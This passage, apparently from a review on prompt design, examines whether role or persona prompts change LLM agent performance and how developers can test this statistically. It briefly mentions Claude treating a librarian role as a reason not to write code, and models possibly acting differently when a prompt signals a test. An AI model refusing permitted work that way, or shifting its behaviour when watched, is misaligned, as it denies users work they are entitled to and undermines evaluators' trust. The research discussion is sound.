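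Adjusting for a mediator such as answer length can also mislead. For example, a role might lengthen answers to easy questions from 200 to 300 words, and answers to hard questions from 300 to 400. Comparing only the 300-word answers then sets easy questions with the role against hard ones without it, so the role looks helpful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this, but keeping only pairs of similar length selects the cases where the role changed the answer least. Asking for the same answer length with and without the role is safer.

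### Choosing a placebo

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) controls for the length of the added text, although it measures what models appear to believe in a role, not how well they work. Giving Llama 3.3 70B facts about its assigned character produced an effect of 0.88. Neutral facts of the same length, about subjects such as Antarctica, produced 0.33 or 0.36, depending on the version. Added text therefore accounted for about two fifths of the effect. Without this control, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the character.

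Salomon and colleagues included Linnea, the research librarian, partly as a control for length. They had registered a test of whether a biography as long as the engineers', but with nothing about engineering, would leave the results unchanged. Her biography did change the results for Claude Opus 4.8. The content of a persona can therefore matter apart from its length, but the experiment had no neutral text to measure the effect of length alone.

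### Twelve personas at three lengths

Hu and colleagues varied persona length directly, testing each of 12 personas in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. Eight of the personas were experts in fields such as coding and mathematics. The others were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. They tested six models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral, and two small models trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

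MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona prompt, and to 66.3% with the longest. The researchers scored these multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer letters. The model wrote no answer, so answer length can't explain the loss. Prompt length can't explain most of it either, because accuracy fell 3.6 points with the first five tokens and only another 1.7 with the next 145 or so.

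The detailed results count against the idea that claiming expertise caused the damage. The figures closely match those for Qwen2.5-7B, whose default system prompt ends with "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers left that prompt in place for the baseline. They had no expert persona for social sciences or for MMLU's miscellaneous subjects, so they used the helpful assistant persona there, and the shortest version of that persona's prompt is the same sentence.

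In the full table for Qwen, the entire loss comes from these two areas, where accuracy fell by 4.6 and 5.7 points. In science and the humanities, which had matching experts, accuracy stayed at 68.3% and 63.6%. But Hu and colleagues describe losses in all four areas and don't explain the discrepancy.

Among the other models, Mistral lost 1.4 points with matched personas and Llama lost 22. Llama's accuracy in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but its accuracy on the miscellaneous subjects fell only 6 points with the same persona. Lost knowledge alone would not push accuracy below the guessing rate. The persona may have made Llama favor one answer letter, or the scoring may have gone wrong.

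The researchers also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests, and had another model grade their full written answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. However, the paper's full table puts the extraction gain for Qwen at only 0.20. Each category has just ten requests, and the margins of error on the two coding scores are 0.58 and 1.0, so any of these changes could be due to chance.

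The coding loss may have come from an instruction in the long coding persona, which describes an engineer who writes "concise, correct implementations rather than verbose ones with excessive comments". A judge that rewards depth might mark such code down. Averaged over all 12 personas, Qwen's coding score didn't fall (7.48 against 7.40 without a persona). The three versions of each persona differ in instructions as well as length, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

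Refusals provide the best evidence that a label alone can change the model's behavior. With the shortest safety persona, "You are a safety monitor", the model refused 7 more of the 79 jailbreak attempts, a rise of 8.9 percentage points. With the longest version, it refused 14 more, a rise of 17.7 points, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The short label adds almost no length and no explicit instruction, so the model must have inferred what to do from the role. All the safety tests used harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

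Where the persona is placed is unlikely to explain its effects across models. Hu and colleagues found minimal difference between putting personas in the system prompt and putting them in the user's message for Qwen and Mixtral, but a larger difference for Llama.

### Why would a persona hurt recall but help with tone?

Hu and colleagues argue that a persona's effect depends on when the model learned the skill a task needs. Models learn facts and basic reasoning in pretraining, from large amounts of text. They learn tone, format and refusal later, when developers train them to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which strengthens the later skills and interferes with the earlier ones.

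The experiments don't test this hypothesis directly. The researchers didn't look for such a mode inside the models, and the results fit the theory only loosely. The researchers say a persona should damage reasoning, among other skills, but reasoning scores rose by 0.40, which they attribute to better formatting. Scores rose for science and technology but fell for the humanities, though both depend on facts. A direct test would give the model instructions of the same length with no persona. If the theory is right, those instructions should impair recall just as much.

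### When any persona will do

Hu and colleagues compared the matched expert with a control, the average of all 12 personas, which they call random prompting. The table gives MT-Bench scores averaged over the two reasoning models.

| Category | No persona | Average persona | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
| Science and technology | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |
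| All eight categories | 6.65 | 6.74 | 6.73 |

The average persona produced about three quarters of the expert persona's gain in reasoning, four fifths in coding, and a larger gain than the expert in science and technology. Telling the model that it was a storyteller or a humanities scholar helped its coding nearly as much as telling it that it was a software engineer. Hu and colleagues conclude that the added context caused the gains by prompting the long reasoning that these models had learned to produce.

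That conclusion is plausible, but the control can't establish it because none of the 12 texts is neutral. Nearly all of them describe someone capable and careful, and many include instructions to be rigorous or structured. Any of these features, or the length of the texts, could have raised the scores. The comparison is evidence against matched expertise as the cause, but it doesn't show which feature was responsible.

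The coding gain may also be smaller than it looks. For each model, all the personas' coding scores are compared with one baseline on the same ten requests, and the two baselines have margins of error of 1.1 and 1.2 points. If those baselines were low by chance, all 12 personas would appear to help. The average gain over all eight categories was only 0.1.

### Training the persona into the model

Hu and colleagues built on these results with a method called PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling). The model writes requests suited to each persona, then answers each one with and without the persona. It compares the two answers twice, swapping their order, and keeps the persona answer only if it picks that answer both times. The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that reproduces the persona's behavior without the persona text in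 the prompt. A small classifier, called a gate, switches the adapter on or off for each request.

Qwen's overall score across MT-Bench, MMLU and the safety tests was 71.8 without a persona, 72.2 with matched expert prompts and 73.5 with PRISM. Mistral's corresponding scores were 79.9, 71.4 and 81.5. The two reasoning models gained less than a point from PRISM because the gate left the adapter off for at least 97% of requests. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU didn't change, because the gate rarely switched the adapter on for those questions.

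PRISM uses no persona text after training, so a longer prompt can't explain these gains. But the adapter learned from personas that contained instructions, and only from the answers that won a comparison. Training on the better of two ordinary answers might also have improved the model. Hu and colleagues didn't run that control, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the personas themselves.

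Answer length can distort such comparisons, as happened in an early version of Hu and colleagues' method. Mistral graded each answer separately and rated the answers it wrote as a mathematician above its plain ones in 68 of 100 cases. But an outside judge gave the mathematician persona 6.10 for math and the plain model 9.05. Hu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a preference for longer answers, and they switched to comparing answers side by side in both orders. This controls for a preference for whichever answer comes first, but a judge that favors longer answers will still choose the longer one both times.

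### Job titles against procedures

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) separated job titles from instructions more directly in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*. For five tasks in their test suite, MAFBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote machine-learning programs that the researchers ran and scored. They gave the model no role or one of four job titles: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. They tested each of these five options alone, with a plan that the model wrote for itself, with an expert's procedure, and with a tool that describes the dataset.

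The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The ranges cover the scores for the four job titles.

| Prompt | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Job title and plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
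| Procedure, no role | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Procedure and job title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool, no role | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and job title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

On the fifth task, predicting a number, the average error was about 0.067 under nearly every prompt.

Job titles alone had almost no effect. Many scores were identical to the decimal, so GPT-4o-mini probably wrote nearly the same program whatever its title. Adding a plan to the title gave the model more text but didn't help either, so length is unlikely to explain the gains from the procedure. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a role helps when it comes with a workflow. They found the data tool useful only where the model's problem was missing information about the data.

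The size of the procedure's benefit is much less certain. A perfect score in predicting Yelp star ratings usually means that information about the answers has leaked into the test. For example, the expert advice might be to copy examples of rare classes so that the model trains on more of them. If the program does this before setting aside its test data, some rows will appear in both the training and test sets. The jump from 65 to 95 on Volkert could have the same cause.

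The WiFi scores also don't seem comparable. F1 for a single class lies between precision and recall, but the no-role score of 37.3 is below both (40.2 and 45.0), so it must be an average over classes, whereas the scores with the procedure fit the single-class formula. Those scores also fit a test with ten positive cases, of which the programs found eight or nine, while the data tool's two best scores fit a test where 11 out of 13 were found. The programs may have used different test data, and much of the apparent gain could come from how they calculated the score.

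Orogat and colleagues ran each prompt once, on one small model from 2024. A single run is too little to show whether titles add anything to a procedure. On Yelp, the procedure scored 100 with each of the four titles and 96 without one, but one unlucky run without a title would produce the same pattern. The null result for titles alone is more convincing because it recurs across four titles and five tasks.

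### When instructions don't help

Instructions can also fail to help, as Huang (2026) found with skill files in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* A skill file is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four, for data preparation, database queries, statistics and reporting, and nobody edited them. Huang then removed sections to see which ones mattered. Nine model configurations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted 56 tasks three times under each condition, answering in a single reply without tools, and a program checked the answers.

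Huang also wrote a control file about setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the skill files and within 1% of their length.

| Text before the task | All tasks | Data preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 57.1% |
| Full skill | 67.5% | 50.8% |
| Procedure only | 67.5% | 52.4% |
| Procedure and examples | 68.5% | 54.8% |
| Procedure and reference notes | 67.3% | 52.4% |
| Office-supply text | 66.9% | 52.4% |

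None of the skill versions differed significantly from no skill. The full skill scored 0.6 points higher than the office-supply text (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4), which scored 1.4 points lower than no text (−3.4 to 0.6). About 1,000 tokens of irrelevant material therefore lowered these models' scores by a few points at most, which suggests that the length of an ordinary role prompt matters little on short tasks.

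Huang suspects that the skills' general advice conflicted with the data preparation tasks. One task called for filling in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's notes recommended filling in missing numbers with the previous value and missing text with "UNKNOWN", and the model followed the notes. Any role prompt that describes professional habits could conflict with a task in the same way.

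But conflict can't explain most of the loss, because the office-supply text caused three quarters of it without giving any advice on data. The differences are also small. Of the 126 combinations of task and model, 72 passed with no text, 66 with the office-supply text, and 64 with the full skill.

Adding a line that gave the task priority over the skill raised the overall score to 68.7%, but data preparation recovered only to 51.6%.

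The benchmark may have been unable to detect a good skill, because most tasks either left little room for improvement or were too hard for the models. Only 17 had a pass rate between 30% and 80% without help. Huang also didn't test a skill written by an expert, though he cites an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills curated by people raised performance by 16.2 points and those written by models brought no overall benefit. The content of an instruction seems to matter more than its presence, and a model's general advice to itself may add little information the model didn't already have.

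### How much a specification can matter

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 programming problems from 41 code repositories. Some of the problems would take a professional hours or days, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Agents normally received a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. In one experiment, they received only the description.

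| Model | Full specification | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Each agent lost about two thirds of its successes, a drop of 17.5 points for one and 14.5 for the other. These drops are far larger than the usual effect of a role line on accuracy, but not all of the lost successes reflect worse work. In one problem, the agent has to add Google Books as a source of information for a library website. The tests require a function called `stage_from_google_books`, a name that appears in the requirements but not in the description. An agent could build a working feature and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

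Other requirements change what the software should do. For example, the website may use Google Books only when a request has two particular settings switched on, and an agent can't infer that rule from the description. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the tests reject some valid solutions, but they didn't measure how many. Removing the requirements while keeping the function names would have given a better estimate of how much agents benefit from knowing what the software should do.

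Each agent in this experiment was limited to 50 turns and $2. In the main results, which had the same turn limit but apparently no cost limit, GPT-5 solved 41.8%. The spending limit may therefore have mattered about as much as the specification. Longer prompts can also affect an agent by using more of its budget, as Kassis found when long scientific profiles used up the agents' tokens.

### What no experiment has separated

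No study has yet tested a role line, a detailed procedure, and neutral text of the same length in every combination, with repeated runs on long agent tasks. Orogat and colleagues came closest by combining titles with procedures, but they used short tasks and did not repeat their runs. Huang controlled length carefully but tested no roles. Deng and colleagues used long tasks but kept the role fixed. A role may therefore still help an agent apply a good procedure over many steps, even if the role does nothing alone.

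Existing studies also don't separate identity from the behavior it implies. Salomon and colleagues suggest testing Ron, the minimalist engineer, without the sentence about his short code, and testing that sentence without the rest of his biography, but they ran neither version. Wang, Lester and Srivastava found that a personality's habits carried over less well to new stories when they removed its action words, but they changed other wording at the same time.

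No experiment could completely separate a role from instructions, because the role's label implies some. A model that understands "careful reviewer" has received a vague instruction to check things. An experimenter can still write that instruction out in full and see whether the label adds anything. The label could also do harm that a written procedure would not, because a model may infer limits that the developer never intended. Claude, for example, took being a librarian as a reason not to write code.

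## How can someone test whether a role helps their own agent?

A developer can test whether a role helps by running the agent on the same tasks with six versions of its prompt, designed to separate the effect of the role from the effects of the instructions and the added words. The hard part is finding enough tasks, because detecting a 5-point difference in completion takes roughly 600, and several leading benchmarks of long agent work have fewer than 150.

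### Six versions of one prompt

Suppose the agent has to fix a fault in a Python project. It receives the same user message in every version:

> The export command writes dates in the server's local time. Make it write them in UTC. Do not edit anything in the tests folder, and finish with a summary of no more than 100 words.

Only the text added to the system prompt changes.

| Version | Added text |
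|---|---|
| No role | None |
| Placebo | Ocean currents carry warm water from the tropics toward the poles along several major routes. |
| Role only | You are a senior software engineer with many years of experience maintaining large Python projects. |
| Instructions only | Read each file before you edit it. Reproduce the fault before you fix it. Run the whole test suite after every change. |
| Role and instructions | You are a senior software engineer with many years of experience maintaining large Python projects. Read each file before you edit it. Reproduce the fault before you fix it. Run the whole test suite after every change. |
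| Mismatched role | You are a senior pastry chef with many years of experience running large hotel kitchens. |

The placebo and both roles are 15 words long. The rules about the tests folder and the summary are in the user message so that a program can check them in all six versions.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Role only and no role | What does adding the line change in practice? |
| Placebo and no role | Do 15 extra words matter, whatever they are about? |
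| Role only and placebo | Does the role do more than add words? |
| Role only and mismatched role | Does it matter which expertise the role claims? |
| Instructions only and no role | Do the instructions help? |
| Role and instructions, and instructions only | Does the role add anything to good instructions? |

The last comparison matters most to a developer whose prompt already contains good instructions. It doesn't fully control for length, so if a seventh version is feasible, it should combine the instructions with the placebo.

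A mismatched role is not a neutral control, because it might itself make the agent do worse. The model might take the pastry chef role as a reason not to write code, as Claude did with the librarian role. Comparing both roles with the placebo shows whether the engineer role helped or the chef role did harm. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, replacing a character's facts with facts about other characters weakened the effect without removing it.

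The placebo text also needs to be chosen carefully. *The Quine Test* (2026) sensibly used 529 words about ocean currents, a topic unrelated to the task. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents, repeated a legal notice at every step as a placebo. The notice had a small but detectable effect (p = .041), though repeating the real instructions had an effect about ten times as large. The notice also described the simulation as "research and evaluation purposes only", and a model may act differently when its prompt indicates that it is being tested.

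### When the role and the instructions interact

A role might help only when it comes with instructions. The six versions can test this with a difference between differences:

> (role and instructions − instructions only) − (role only − no role)

This estimate combines four noisy scores instead of two, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about twice as many tasks.

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three persona conditions, three output formats and three levels of urgency. The persona conditions were no persona, a generic developer, and a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. Five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini generation each wrote single answers to 164 short Python problems. In the four standard models, the average pass rate differed by less than 2 points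 between persona conditions. But some combinations did much worse than the separate effects of persona, format and urgency predicted. GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 points below that prediction with the senior persona, JSON output and moderate urgency.

Part of that shortfall may come from how Jadhav and colleagues made the prediction. They added three effects to one baseline score, which is the same as adding the three single-change scores and subtracting the baseline twice. If the baseline were 3 points too low by chance, every prediction would be 6 points too high. GPT-4o-mini's baseline was 73.8%, well below its 79.5% average across the conditions without a persona. A developer who wants to measure an interaction should therefore run the no-role version more often than the others.

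### What to hold fixed

The model version, reasoning effort, tools, output settings, starting files and scoring program should be identical in all six versions. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested tools instead of roles in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*. They kept the role and guidelines word for word the same on 400 mathematical statements and changed only the list of tools, so that the effect of better wording couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a better tool.

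The developer should also read the whole prompt the software sends, because it may already contain a role. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one benchmark whose system prompt opens with "You are an AI agent working on a specific task".

Every version needs the same budget and the same stopping rule, such as ending the run when the agent submits its work or after eight hours. The limit should be generous, or the test may measure which prompt uses fewer tokens. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, allows eight hours per task. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with ample time and computing power, then chose limits that rarely affected the scores. If the real agent will have a tight budget, the developer should also test it with that budget.

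Running the versions in random order, rather than finishing one before starting the next, spreads the effects of any change at the model's provider across all of them. Failed calls to the provider should be handled the same way in every version.

### What to record

- **Completion.** Tests that the agent can't see or edit decide whether it finished the task.
- **Instruction adherence.** A program checks the trajectory for edits to the tests folder and counts the words in the summary.
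- **Consistency.** Several runs of each task give an estimate of pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed.
- **Cost.** This includes tokens, money and time, for failed runs as well as successful ones.
- **Where failure begins.** Someone who doesn't know which version produced the trajectory marks the earliest mistake that the agent never repaired.

The number of steps is a poor guide to where a run went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. It is therefore better to record the stage of the work, such as finding the fault or editing the code, along with the step number.

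*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) automated something similar for a system that answers questions from company documents. It ran 739 questions ten times each and traced every difference between runs to the stage where it first appeared. The share of differences traced to each stage depended on how similar two texts had to be to count as the same, so a developer who copies the method should set that threshold before looking at the results.

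### Comparing results task by task

Since all versions attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them on each task and not just by their totals. Tasks that both versions complete, or that both fail, don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which they disagree. If *b* tasks succeed only with the role and *c* only without it, the statistic is

> χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

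and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each disagreement as a coin flip and calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example that compares an old and a new method on the same 20 tasks. Both succeed on 7 tasks and both fail on 4, while only the new method succeeds on 8 and only the old one on 1. The new method's success rate is therefore 35 percentage points higher. If each of the nine tasks where the results differ were equally likely to favor either method, a split of 8 to 1 or more uneven would occur 3.9% of the time.

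The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many tasks the role fixed and how many it broke. Suppose an agent completes 15 more tasks out of 155 with the role than without it. If the role fixed 23 and broke 8, the exact p-value is about .01, but if it fixed 40 and broke 25, the p-value is about .08.

### How many tasks does the test need?

The number of tasks depends on ψ, the share on which the two versions disagree, and δ, the difference the developer wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is

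> *n* = (1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

On each task the difference is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of that difference is ψ if the role has no effect and ψ − δ² if the true effect is δ. The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 makes the sample large enough for a true effect of δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time.

| Tasks with different results (ψ) | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
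|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 311 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 155 | 625 | 3,900 |
| 30% | 233 | 938 | 5,900 |

The developer can estimate ψ by running the no-role version twice on a few dozen tasks. Two runs of the same prompt often give different results. If an agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, one run would succeed and the other fail on 32% of tasks, on average. The two runs also show how large a difference can appear when nothing has changed. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), rerunning an unchanged customer-service agent three days later gave an average difference of zero, but the 95% interval ran from about −7 to +7 points.

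Many online sample-size calculators assume that each version gets its own set of tasks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five models with one another on four benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, the calculation for shared questions typically gave less than half as many questions as the calculation for separate sets. Some people adjust the answer from a separate-sets calculator by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. With three of the five tools Kotawala checked, this gives about half the correct number. In Kotawala's example, it gives 515 questions when the test needs 1,028.

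### How large are current agent benchmarks?

The next table gives the smallest difference that each benchmark could detect with 80% probability, assuming one run per task, pass-or-fail scoring and disagreement on 20% of tasks. The benchmark sizes come from Artificial Analysis, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
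|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 15 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 108 | 12 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 132 | 11 |
| APEX-Agents-AA (professional services) | 452 | 6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 5 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA (company databases) | 1,117 | 4 |

AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, so its figure is only approximate. Some of these benchmarks run each task several times, which would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

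A set of 66 tasks could still detect a role that makes each step more reliable, because errors compound over a long task. But it would miss an effect of a few points, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence about whether the role helps.

Money also limits how much someone can test. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, a full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost $4,700 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, which would be about $14 per attempt for Opus. At that price, running six versions once each on 625 tasks would cost about $53,000. The leaderboard's margins of about ±3 points cover only variation between runs, not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

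Stopping early can save money when the versions differ a lot. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished benchmarks to see how soon a partial run could reliably identify the better of two agents. It took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, 25% in τ-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. These figures measure agreement with the full benchmark, which may itself pick the wrong agent for new tasks. They also come from comparing whole agents, which probably differ more than two prompts for the same agent. A developer who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as *p* falls below .05 will find too many false effects, so the stopping rule has to be set before the test begins.

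### Why ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

Suppose a developer runs 20 tasks ten times each, and the role reliably fixes three tasks and breaks one. Counting every run separately gives 30 runs that succeed only with the role and 10 that succeed only without it, for a p-value of .002. But only four tasks showed any difference, and a 3-to-1 split has a p-value of .63. The extra runs show that the role changes the results on those four tasks, but they don't provide evidence about how it would affect other tasks.

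Repeated runs are useful because a single run is noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Scores varied even when the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, was set to zero.

With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each version per task, the variance of the average difference is roughly

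> (*V* + *R*/*K*) / *n*

where *V* is how much the role's true effect varies from task to task, and *R* is the noise between runs. More runs reduce only *R*, while more tasks reduce both parts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case for a single score in which a second run of every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

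McNemar's test takes one result per task. If each task is run several times, the developer should average the results for each version, then take the difference between the versions on each task. A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the average difference. A program draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of a task together, and recalculates the average difference thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and repeated results.

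### Testing many roles at once

Six versions make 15 pairs, and a developer who tests every pair at the 5% level will often find a "significant" difference by chance. The same problem weakens the results on demographic roles, which allowed 345 comparisons. The simplest precaution is to choose one main comparison before the test starts and treat the others as secondary.

Holm's method corrects for making several comparisons. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below .05/5, the next smallest below .05/4, and so on, until one misses its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones don't count as significant. Meeting the strictest threshold takes about 50% more tasks than a single comparison at .05. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala puts the requirement at 2.11 times as many tasks.

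A developer screening dozens of roles may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of even one. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) applied it to 23 comparisons, four of which had p-values below .05. After correction, the strongest result (p = .003) was borderline and the other three narrowly missed significance.

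Picking the highest-scoring role also tends to overstate its benefit, because its score is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 roles on 155 tasks. None of the roles has any real effect, but each one's results differ from the baseline on 20% of the tasks by chance. The best role will look about 5 points better than the baseline on average. To check whether the gain is real, the developer should compare the winner with the baseline on tasks that weren't used to choose it. This is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for the other 19 roles.

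The fresh tasks should also come from different projects where possible. Twenty faults in the same repository may all reward the same habit.

### When long tasks cost too much

Some tasks are too large to repeat hundreds of times. Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced "Challenges", each a single project that would have taken a team of experts months. A developer with work like this can test a role on parts of it.

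A tester can save the files and the agent's record at several points in a long run with no role, then start all six versions from each point and score the next piece of work. Every version gets the same record, so only the added text differs. This method can underestimate the role's effect, because the agent's earlier replies are all examples of how it works without the role. It also misses any effect the role would have had on the run up to that point.

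Segments from the same run are related, so they count for less than separate tasks. If a run supplies *m* segments and the correlation between their results is *r*, the required number of segments grows by a factor of

> 1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*

With 20 segments from each of 30 runs and a correlation of 0.1 between segments of the same run, the factor is 2.9, so the 600 segments give about as much information as 207 independent ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, accounts for this correlation by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's turns together.

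A developer can learn more from each full run by checking at fixed points whether the agent still follows an instruction. For example, the user message might require a ticket number in every commit message (the note saved with each change to the code). A program can then check the latest commit after 50, 100 and 200 actions to show whether one version stops following the rule sooner. Some runs will end before action 200, and the longer runs may be the ones that went badly, so the developer should report how many runs reached each point.

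With few tasks, a confidence interval is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. If a role fixes 8 of 60 tasks and breaks 4, the estimated gain is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +18, so the role might do slight harm or a lot of good. Huang recommends deciding in advance how large a gain would matter, and calling the comparison unresolved if the data can't show whether the gain is that large. Claiming that a role makes no difference also requires a limit set in advance. With a limit of 3 points, for example, the whole interval has to lie between −3 and +3.

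### When the result expires

A test result applies to the model version that produced it. Jadhav and colleagues found a large shortfall for combined prompts in both GPT-4o models but none on average in the GPT-4.1 models, so switching between models from the same company can change the result. It is safer to test with a dated model version, if the provider offers one, because a general model name may switch to a new model without notice.

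Terminal-Bench's rules for its own updates also work for a role test. If the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources change, the agents need to run again. If only the scoring program is corrected, regrading the saved work is enough, and a documentation change requires neither. A role test also needs new runs when the method of summarizing the agent's history changes, since this may affect how much of the role text the model still sees.

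The developer doesn't always need to test all six versions again for a new model. They can rerun the main comparison on the saved tasks and return to the full design if the interval has moved enough to change the decision. If the new model completes nearly all of the tasks, the test needs harder ones.
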